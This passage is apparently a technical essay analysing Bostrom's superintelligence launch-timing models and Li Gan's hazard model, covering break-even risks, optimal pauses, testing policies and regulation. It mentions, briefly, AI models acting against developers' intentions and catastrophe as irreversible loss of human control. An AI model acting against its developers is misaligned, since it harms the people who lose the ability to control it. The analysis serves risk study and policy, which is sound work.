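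Her refusal suggests that she values the second 40 years less than the first. How much less depends on how many years heads would have to give her before she would flip the coin. That number is a little over 100 with a power of 0.74 and about 41,000 with a power of 0.1.

We can avoid choosing a curve by asking whether she would accept a coin flip that gives her 1,400 years of life on heads and death on tails. This is the same gamble as a launch with a 50% risk, so if she refuses, her break-even risk is below 50%, whatever formula describes her preferences. A power of 0.74 implies that she would readily accept. Perhaps she would, but the health economists' estimates concern lifespans that people have some experience of, and Bostrom has to extend them to lives many times longer than anyone has lived. Someone who would take a large risk at eighty to gain another decade may have no settled view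 about how much she values centuries of extra life.

Some people think that more life adds little after a certain age. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, in which a person is like a cup that about seventy years of life can fill. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that someone who dies before the normal age has been cheated of part of her fair share of life. If living to 500 became normal, the fair share would presumably rise to 500 years, but the cup would stay the same size.

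On the full cup view, years after seventy don't count, so most of the gain from a successful launch disappears. Suppose a thirty-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before she turns seventy, and a successful launch would give her all 40. Her break-even risk is then 1 − 37/40, or about 8%. If the launch also made those years twice as good, it would be 54%. A man of seventy-five has little to gain or lose on this view, because his cup is already full. Bostrom accepts that anyone who held the view should want a considerably later launch.

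He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with what usually comes with it. Extra years of pain, loneliness and failing health may well be worth little, but after a successful launch people would have their strength back and their friends would still be alive. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged eighty and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. When the researchers asked the surviving patients again a year later, they were willing to give up even less.

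That is good evidence, at least for those patients, against the idea that people have had enough life by seventy. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would ever have enough. An eighty-five-year-old who refuses to give up her next eleven months shows that one more year matters to someone who has very few left. She may not feel the same about a year that came after a thousand others, and the 97% depends on those later years.

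### Caring about more than one's own years

The go/no-go model compares options by the average remaining years of life of everyone alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that most people don't judge their lives this way. If the average person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000, he writes, they wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would more likely find the question absurd.

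Nobody has run that survey, so this is only a plausible guess. The reaction would also be harder to interpret, because some people would refuse because they don't believe in thousand-year lives, some because they don't want one, and some because they are thinking of their children. Haggstrom anticipates the reply that people are confused about what they want and that the model describes their wishes better than they can. He calls that paternalism, and he doesn't favor it when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also thinks people should be asked for their consent, which is a separate objection.

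Bostrom says that an old woman might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, but the grandson might want an earlier one for hers, so these wishes roughly cancel. If she has 10 years left and he has 70, the discounted formula with a 3% discount rate gives a break-even risk of 76% for her alone and 31% for him alone. If each cares about the other as much as about themselves, her break-even risk falls to 54% and his rises to the same level.

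A wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out in this way, because it pushes everyone who has it toward caution. Someone can want this for its own sake without thinking that people who don't exist yet have interests, just as she can want a forest to outlast her. Suppose she cares about humanity's survival as much as about the rest of her own life, and thinks humanity would survive without superintelligence. With 3% discounting, her break-even risk falls from 44% to 28%. If she cares about humanity's survival five times as much, the risk falls to 12%. Without discounting, the weaker wish would change her break-even risk very little, because the 1,400 years would far outweigh it.

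Haggstrom also objects to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive. He calls the passage announcing it "a kind of deniability clause", because if critics find the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say he was only exploring the view that led to them. Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but he thinks it is worth finding out what it implies by itself because it could be one part of a more complicated ethics. He adds that voters and governments attend far more to living citizens than to distant generations. Philosophers often work this way, and there is nothing wrong with it, but a break-even risk calculated by leaving out part of what matters can't serve as the limit on acceptable risk once that part is included.

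### What "never" would be like

The estimate that people would live another 40 years without superintelligence assumes that medicine does not improve. If ordinary research raised the average remaining life to 80 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 94%, or from 44% to 28% with discounting. At 200 years, it would be 86%, or 12% with discounting. If ordinary research stopped aging, so that people lived 1,400 years without superintelligence, a launch could improve life but not lengthen it. The break-even risk would then be zero if life stayed as good as before, and 50% if it became twice as good.

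Bostrom agrees that effective anti-aging treatments would be a reason to launch later, and that people should take them into account as soon as they can foresee them. He considers such treatments more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. He tests how a lower death rate would change his launch dates, but he doesn't estimate the probability of one. This is a gap, because the comparison assumes that launching would bring a cure for aging. Progress against aging has been slow, so the 40-year figure may be close to right for someone who is seventy today. It is less reliable for a child, because researchers have many decades to succeed within the child's lifetime.

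Comparing a launch today with never launching is also misleading because most people who oppose a launch today want a later, safer one. Suppose the risk today is 50% and ten years of safety work would halve it. With Bostrom's original life expectancies of 40 more years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, and no discounting, launching today gives people an average of 700 more years. Waiting ten years gives them about 830, even after accounting for those who die in the meantime. Launching today would therefore be a mistake, even though the 50% risk is far below the 97% break-even.

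## How long to wait while safety improves

If ten years of safety work would halve a 50% risk, people alive today do better by waiting those ten years than by launching now. They might do better still by waiting five or twenty years. Bostrom's timing model calculates the launch date that gives them the longest average life.

Before the launch, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the rate drops to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. These rates correspond to the 40 and 1,400 years of remaining life in the go/no-go model. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls as safety work continues, so that after *t* years it is

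*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*)

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If it removes a proportion *g* of the remaining risk each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). For 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.

If the launch comes after *t* years, average remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the average number of years people live before the launch. In the second term, e^(−*m*₀*t*) is the share of today's population still alive on the launch date, the bracket is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/*m*₁ is the average of 1,400 more years that those people live if it does. A longer wait makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to benefit from it.

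### Weighing one more year

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but they would have had a 50% chance of dying in a launch anyway, so their deaths offset only about 1.25 points of the gain, and waiting is better. If the risk is 10%, waiting a year lowers it by only one point. The people who die that year would have had a 90% chance of surviving a launch, so their deaths amount to a loss of 2.25 points, and launching is better.

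The best date comes when the gain and the loss are equal:

*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)

On the left, *rp* is the yearly fall in the risk. The small extra amount *m*₁ is there because the year spent waiting is also a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of what a successful launch brings. On the right is the share of people who die in a year, multiplied by the chance that they would have survived a launch. Solving for *p* gives the risk at the best launch date:

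*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to this level:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The square bracket is today's risk divided by *p**. If this ratio is 2, the risk has to halve before the launch, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by 1/*r* gives the wait in years. If the ratio is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best launch date is today.

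### The risk at launch

The formula for *p** does not include the initial estimate *p*₀, so wherever waiting is worthwhile, the risk at launch is the same whatever the initial risk was. If safety improves by 10% a year, the risk at launch is 18.6%.

| Risk today | Best wait | Risk at launch | Average remaining life if launched today | Average remaining life with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
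| 10% | None | 10% | 1,260 years | 1,260 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 1,120 years | 1,121 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 700 years | 910 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 18.6% | 140 years | 796 years |

Someone who puts today's risk at 90% should wait 5.6 years longer than someone who puts it at 50%, but both should launch once safety work has brought the chance that everyone dies down to 18.6%. The threshold is the same because the decision depends on the remaining risk and on how much another year would lower it, not on how high the risk used to be.

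This assumes that the two of them agree about the rate of progress, but they may well disagree. People who think the risk is 90% often do so because they expect the alignment problem to be very hard. If they expect the risk to fall by only 1% a year, they should wait 26 years and launch at a risk of 69%. If they expect no progress at all, a later launch would be no safer than one today, so *r* is zero and the formula gives 97%, the break-even risk of the go/no-go model.

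The dates look more precise than they are. At a 20% risk, the best wait of eight months adds less than one year to an average life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years instead would lower the average by only about 2%. A reader commenting on the online version of Bostrom's paper calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years and could still expect to live about 1,000 more. A fairly small concern for something the model leaves out, such as future generations, can therefore delay the launch by a decade.

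### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The rate of safety progress affects both how long to wait and how much risk remains when the wait ends. The table applies the formula to five rates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch after a worthwhile wait | Wait if risk today is 20% | Wait if risk today is 50% | Wait if risk today is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 26 years |
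| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves quickly, there is soon little risk left to remove. If the risk of catastrophe halves each year, a 50% risk falls to 3.4% in just under four years. Waiting another year would then reduce it by less than two percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die during that year.

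When safety improves slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If a 50% risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point, but the deaths during that year outweigh a reduction more than twice as large. Launching today is then the best choice, even though it has a 50% chance of killing everyone. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

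Bostrom's own table covers a wider range of progress, from none to 99% a year, and shows the same pattern. It has one misprint, listing a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, when the formula gives 31.4. The reader who calculated the effect of a 10% sacrifice found this error.

The formula also gives the slowest progress at which any wait is worthwhile. If the risk today is 50%, safety work has to cut it by at least 2.3% a year. The minimum is 9.2% a year for a 20% risk, about 20% for a 10% risk, and 37% for a 5% risk. In this model, someone who thinks the risk is fairly low therefore has a reason to delay only if she is quite optimistic about safety research. The dates in the table depend on the rate of progress staying constant, though in practice it would probably change as researchers gained access to more advanced systems.

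Most people will find the 69% figure absurd. It follows from valuing each of the 1,400 years equally, because a 31% chance of 1,400 years averages 434 years, while never launching gives 40. Anyone who rejected the 97% break-even risk because it values all years equally has the same reason to reject this figure. The adjustments that lowered the break-even risk also change the best launch date.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

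The risk at launch can also be written as the break-even risk multiplied by a second factor:

*p** = break-even risk × (*m*₀ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*)

Here ρ is the discount rate. The break-even risk depends on two factors. The first is how much better a successful launch is than never launching. The second compares the reasons to hurry (deaths and impatience) with the speed of safety progress. Without discounting, and with safety progress of 10% a year, their product is 97% × 0.19, or 18.6% as before.

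A discount rate of 3% lowers the break-even risk to 44%, because distant years count for less, and raises the second factor to 0.34, because people want the benefits sooner. Their product, the risk at launch, is 15%, so the launch comes somewhat later. If life after the launch is also twice as good as before, the break-even risk is 72% and the risk at launch is 25%.

The break-even risk cannot exceed 100%, however good life after the launch might be, so with this discount rate and this pace of safety work, the risk at launch cannot exceed 34%. Bostrom concludes that making that life a thousand times better would change little. Once it is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and people facing a high risk can still improve that chance by waiting.

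These waits come from Bostrom's tables:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| The same, with value rising as the power 0.74 of discounted years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

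In the first two columns, the adjustments move the launch date by a few years at most. In the last column, the wait ranges from 14 to 76 years, because when safety improves slowly, even a slightly lower target for the risk takes decades to reach. Some of the longest waits amount to never launching. With 3% discounting and an initial risk of 95% that falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 784 years. At the model's death rate, about 25 of today's eight billion people would still be alive by then.

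A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and life after launch is no better than before, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people dislike putting off the better life. The effect also depends on the pace of safety work. With an 80% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the higher rate lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31, even if life becomes twice as good.

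The last row of the table assumes risk aversion, meaning that a person values her thousandth year less than her tenth. This makes her wait longer, and the risk at launch now depends on her starting estimate. With progress of 10% a year, the risk at launch is 17.9% for someone who starts with an estimate of 20% and 21.6% for someone who starts with 99%. The second person waits fourteen years and has by then had some of the years she values most, so she has slightly less to lose.

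The same power curve produces some very short waits. For a 20% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 3.1 days, in which safety work would achieve almost nothing. The wait appears because the model counts a person's years from today, and the curve makes the first few days extremely valuable.

### How many people die during the wait

The timing model's death rate is too high for the near future. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people, which is less than a third of the model's rate. The average can still be 40 years with this lower rate today, because most people now alive will die several decades from now, when they are old. The model's constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few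 years.

This matters a great deal for timing, though not for the go/no-go model, which uses only the average. With a death rate of 0.8% and the simplest model's other assumptions, the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Someone who starts at a 20% risk would wait about eleven years instead of eight months. With 3% discounting and a life twice as good after the launch, the risk at launch falls from 25% to 16%. These figures are rough, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but they suggest the published waits are too short.

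Better medicine would lengthen the wait further by lowering the death rate. If safety improves by 10% a year, halving the model's high starting death rate to 1/80 would raise the best wait from eight months to 6.6 years for a 20% risk, and from 9.4 years to 15 for a 50% risk. A cure for aging would have a larger effect. If people could live 1,400 years without a launch, in the simplest model they should keep waiting as long as the risk keeps falling, because a launch would not lengthen their lives.

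Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch advanced AI in fifty years, when the risk would be very low. With five years at the old death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, there would be roughly as many deaths during the wait as there are in nine and a half years now.

He also tests changes in the death rate in a more elaborate model, where safety work progresses quickly at first and then slows, life after the launch is twice as good, and people are averse to risk. The table shows the case in which the system is ready today and the death rate changes immediately.

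| Death rate before launch | Discount rate | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk | Wait at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1/40 | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1/1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom describes the waits in the third row as longer but not dramatically so, although at an 80% risk the wait nearly triples. The early burst of safety progress and the discount rate both keep the waits from growing more. Even when almost nobody dies, people who discount at 3% have a reason to hurry, because they want the better life soon.

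The bottom row differs from the second in both the death rate and the discount rate, so it doesn't show the effect of medicine alone. The single-rate formula separates the two. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, with life twice as good after the launch, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% adds only one year to the wait at ordinary death rates. Lowering the death rate to 1/1,400 adds about seven years at a 3% discount rate and nearly twelve at 1.5%. Better medicine therefore lengthens the wait much more than a lower discount rate does, especially for people who are patient.

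### Could medicine get there first?

Several readers of the online version objected that ordinary medical research might extend lives before any launch. One complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety work in great detail but considers medical progress only in a side test.

Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, but that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when such systems would be available to help. He also thought there was a decent chance that existing methods of preserving people's brains or bodies for later revival work, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

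He also expects that if the death rate changes sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, it will more likely rise than fall. Systems just short of superintelligence could help people make new biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones, or raise the stakes between rival states enough to cause a war. The top row of the table shows how a doubled death rate would shorten the wait.

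In his reply, he gives reasons to doubt that a breakthrough will come soon, but he doesn't say how likely one would have to be to change the decision. The simplest model gives a rough answer. Suppose the risk today is 20%, safety improves by 10% a year, and a medical breakthrough might give everyone still alive 1,400 years even without a launch. If the breakthrough would come in five years or not at all, a chance of about 18% would justify waiting to find out. Even a certain breakthrough would not quite be worth waiting ten years for, because 22% of people in the model would die before it came.

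That last result depends on the inflated death rate. At the actual rate, about 8% of people would die in those ten years. Waiting would then give people a longer average life than launching today, even if the breakthrough never came, because the risk of the launch would have fallen from 20% to 7%.

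## When a pause buys the most safety, and what can be learned during it

The single-rate formula assumes that safety work progresses equally fast before and after researchers have a superintelligent system to study. Bostrom doubts this, and his multiphase model lets the rate change once such a system exists.

### A burst of progress

In the first phase, nobody can yet deploy superintelligence. Researchers study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will also work on superintelligence, so safety improves at a moderate rate. The second phase is a deliberate pause between having a deployable system and launching it. Researchers can examine the real system, run it under restrictions, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. As the easier problems run out, the rate falls back to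 roughly what it was in the first phase, and after several more years it becomes very slow.

The risk at launch is today's risk reduced by all the safety work done so far:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*R*(*t*))

To get *R*(*t*), Bostrom multiplies the continuous rate of progress in each period by the years spent in it, and adds up the results.

To illustrate how this changes the best wait with invented numbers, suppose people discount at 3% a year and expect life to be twice as good after the launch. They should keep waiting whenever the risk is above the level that the single-rate formula gives for the current rate of progress.

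| Time since the pause began | Yearly fall in risk | Launch if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 months | 70% | 3% |
| Next 12 months | 40% | 7% |
| Next 5 years | 10% | 25% |
| Later | 1% | 61% |

A system with a 50% risk at the start of the pause would be down to 33% after four months and 20% after sixteen. The risk would then fall by only a tenth a year, and 20% is already below the new limit of 25%, so the best pause is sixteen months. The best pause is also sixteen months for a system that starts at 20%, but it is four months for one that starts at 5% and nearly four years for one that starts at 80%. Without the burst, if safety had improved by a steady 10% a year, the best pause for the 50% system would have been longer, at 6.7 years, and the risk at launch higher, at 25%.

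Bostrom's results follow this pattern. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In many cases it lasts exactly 1.3 years, which is about when the fast progress ends.

If time is so valuable once the system exists, it may be better to build it sooner. In the invented example, a month at the start of the pause reduces the risk by as much as two years of earlier work at 5% a year. Bostrom therefore also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, a deployable system would arrive in five years by default, and the best plan is to launch after only 1.3 years. Even when the best launch date is later than the default, people may do better to hurry through the first phase and use the time they save for a longer pause.

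The second half of the maxim is easier to defend than the first. Bostrom's model assumes the burst of safety progress will be the same size however little groundwork researchers have done. But if they need years to develop the methods they would use on the finished system, hurrying through the first phase would make the burst smaller. The model also treats a finished but unlaunched system as harmless, because it places all the danger from the AI itself on launch day.

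### The danger of keeping a powerful system

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) drops that assumption and applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to the AI itself. A lab faces a state hazard for as long as it operates a powerful model, because the model might act against its developers' intentions at any time. Each time the lab trains a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, it also faces a step hazard. A pause in development stops the step hazard but not the state hazard.

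Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In his main scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control. People might survive that, so his probabilities are not values of *p*.

His hazard rate is

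λ = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly state hazard of the current model, *k* is the hazard of each unit of added capability, and speed is how much capability the lab adds per month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both hazards. In the main scenario, what researchers learn from an early model reduces the hazard from every later model by the same proportion.

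Adding up the hazard over the 18 months gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable and improving fastest.

A month's pause has two effects. It adds a month of exposure to the current model, *w*, and it adds an amount *m* to the stock of knowledge, which reduces the cumulative hazard still to come, *A*. If development then continues along the same path as before, the pause saves about

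*mA* − *w*

At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause would save 0.117 of cumulative hazard and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The saving shrinks as development continues. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is dangerous to keep and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

The value of a pause also depends on how the lab uses its computing power during it. If the lab moves the computing power it was using for capability research into safety, a month's pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

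### Early or late?

Bostrom advises saving the pause for the end, while Gan's main scenario favors pausing at the beginning. Putting Bostrom's assumptions into Gan's formula shows why they differ. If all the danger comes at a single launch, keeping the system adds none, so *w* is zero and *A* stays at its full value until launch day. A month's pause is then worth *mA* whenever it comes, and the best time is when *m*, the productivity of safety research, is highest. For Bostrom, that is just after the system becomes available.

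In Gan's main scenario, safety research doesn't become more productive over time, and knowledge gained early protects people for longer. He also tests what happens if its productivity triples over the period, and if half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the most capable models. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research into safety.

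| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting produces a noticeable gain only when both conditions hold. Even then, the gain is three percentage points, and the best time to start the pause is halfway through development. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start under both conditions is month 26, and the gain is about six points.

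But a gradual tripling is much milder than the burst Bostrom has in mind. Gan's formulas imply that for a short pause in month 15 to save as much as one at the start, safety research would have to be about twice as productive by then. For a pause in month 17, a month before the end, it would have to be about five times as productive. In the invented example, research at the start of the pause was more than twenty times as productive as research at 5% a year, which would easily be enough.

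Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches the top of his scale, perhaps because a system still under control could help make its successors safe. In Bostrom's model, the most dangerous decision comes at about that point. If danger continues past it, knowledge gained late can still prevent a lot of harm, and Gan finds that late delays do better.

The disagreement is therefore about facts that nobody knows yet. A late pause is better if researchers can safely contain the finished system and learn far more from studying it than from studying its predecessors. An early pause is better if lessons from weaker systems carry over and the strongest systems are dangerous even inside the lab. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system, but the size of that burst is an assumption.

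Gan leaves out ordinary deaths, which are the main reason to hurry in Bostrom's models. Including them would not make full speed the better plan in this scenario. About 0.8% of the world's population would die during a 12-month pause, but the pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. It would save more lives than were lost during it, even if only a small fraction of people died when humans lost control.

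### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. The delay limit stands in for the lead over a rival, who does not appear in the model. Both ideas come from current proposals to pace AI development, including those of the forecasting group AI Futures Project and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

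The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, shared among three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. In the main scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months altogether. Development can last at most 30 months, the usual 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit.

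A real plan also has to leave some computing power for development. Gan proposes that the lab spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so development that would have taken half of the lab's computing power takes an eighth a year later, and the lab puts the rest into safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

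If the productivity of safety research is at 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Full-speed development leaves a 75% chance in the main scenario, but there Gan assumes that safety research is more productive. Full speed would be riskier at the lower productivity, so comparing 8% with 75% understates the plan's benefit. At the main scenario's productivity, the plan leaves a 2% chance.

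Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. Almost all of the loss comes at the beginning, because they get nothing until month 30. It looks small over five years because services in the later years are worth far more. A regulator who was confident in the main scenario's productivity could choose a plan with 7.5 months of safety work first and some service to customers during development. Customers would then lose 4.1% over five years, but the chance of catastrophe would again be 8%.

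A ceiling on monthly hazard can also backfire. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as assumed, but full-speed development still had a 75% risk, a lab that slowed down just enough to obey the ceiling would finish 52 months late. The chance of catastrophe would rise by 20 percentage points because the lab would spend so long operating dangerous models. Even a low monthly hazard can add up to a high total, and 30 months at the ceiling would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's plan does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

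Gan says these figures are judgments, and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. He takes the 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, a strict safety regime is assumed to lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that much. His model assumes that a year's pause would work this well, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

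The structure of the argument is more useful than the percentages. A government that promises both low risk and a short delay is assuming that safety research is productive enough to deliver them. Without evidence for that, it can fix either the risk or the delay it will accept and let the other vary.

### A policy instead of a date

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker knows the risk and how fast it falls. If she can learn more during the pause, she can plan what to do after each possible result instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

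Suppose *p* is either 1% or 60%, with equal probability, and she can find out which by running a test. A successful launch is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. She discounts at 3% and expects life after a launch to be as good as it is now, so never launching is worth 56. Her average risk is 30.5%, so launching today without the test is worth 69.5.

If she has to choose between launching and never launching, she can use the test to launch if the risk is 1% and refuse if it is 60%. The average of 99 and 56 is 77.5, eight points more than she would get without the test. With Bostrom's death rate, she should be willing to wait up to eight years for the result, even if nobody makes the system safer in the meantime.

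The test has this value only because the result can change her decision. Without discounting, her break-even risk would be 97%, so she would prefer launching at 60% risk to never launching. If those were her only options, she would launch whatever the result and have no reason to wait for the test.

Now suppose that safety work also reduces either risk by 10% a year, and that she can launch whenever she likes.

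| Plan | Value if the risk is 1% | Value if the risk is 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Launch today | 99 | 40 | 69.5 |
| Launch on the best fixed date, in 6.6 years | 86 | 66 | 76 |
| Test today, then launch at once or in 13 years | 99 | 70 | 84.5 |

Because the best fixed date is a compromise between the two cases, she waits 6.6 years for almost nothing if the system is safe and launches about six years too early if it is dangerous. Much of the value of testing comes from launching a safe system sooner, so people impatient for the benefits have as much reason to want good tests as people who fear the risk.

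Bostrom's testing model is a more realistic version of this. When a deployable system first exists, the decision-maker thinks its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk. After each result, the decision-maker updates her estimate and decides whether to launch or wait.

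A single result of this kind gives fairly little information. Suppose the first test comes when safety work has cut each of the seven possible risk levels by a fifth, lowering the average from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the average to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Repeated results can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but Bostrom notes that they are usually not enough to separate a 10% risk from a 20% one.

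He compares the best policy that uses test results with the best fixed pause for someone who starts out equally ignorant but runs no tests. Under the testing policy, systems that keep passing launch early, usually within a year or two, and those that keep failing wait longer. Testing always improves the expected outcome, in some scenarios mainly by shortening the wait and in others mainly by lowering the risk at launch. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly because the model's tests are infrequent and crude. Real tests might be worth more, since they can also show researchers what to fix.

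### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have studied the broader problem of how widely to use a new technology while still learning about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might be misused. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

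The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that faster technological growth is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology would do more harm if it turned out to be dangerous, so it becomes more important to learn whether it is dangerous before adopting it. On this view, rapid progress in AI could strengthen the case for caution even as it increases the benefits people give up by waiting.

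Gans (2024) asks the same question but emphasizes learning through use, since some harms show up only when people use a technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers, which is hard to judge before companies adopt it. Slowing adoption would then also slow the learning. The argument is much weaker when people can neither withdraw the technology nor repair the damage.

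That condition rules out launching superintelligence to learn whether it kills everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to use the lesson. Gans's argument applies much better to weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and study. It is uncertain how much those failures reveal about a superintelligence, and the choice between an early and a late pause in Gans's model depends on the same uncertainty. If the lessons carry over, releasing weaker systems step by step improves safety, but if the most serious dangers appear only at the highest level of capability, years of good experience with weaker systems could be falsely reassuring.

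*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In it, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. The company learns both by scaling up, which risks locking in harm, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. It may know more than the regulator, and it may also care too little about the harm or gain too much from success.

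Their solution is a cap on the technology's scale that rises over time and responds to new evidence. The regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if she were in charge and had only her own information. She forbids the company to go faster but lets it go more slowly. The company is at least as eager to expand as she is, so if it holds back, it has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile for everyone. In the earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the regulator similarly raises a quota when more research seems worth the risk and lowers it when she becomes more worried.

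Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than theirs across the different things the company might know and want. When the technology has a finite number of levels, their policy is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon partway through. By contrast, new evidence could make her regret a fixed launch date. But she still has to start with some belief about how dangerous the technology is. The guarantee protects her if the company hides information or has bad incentives, but not if her belief about the danger is wrong.

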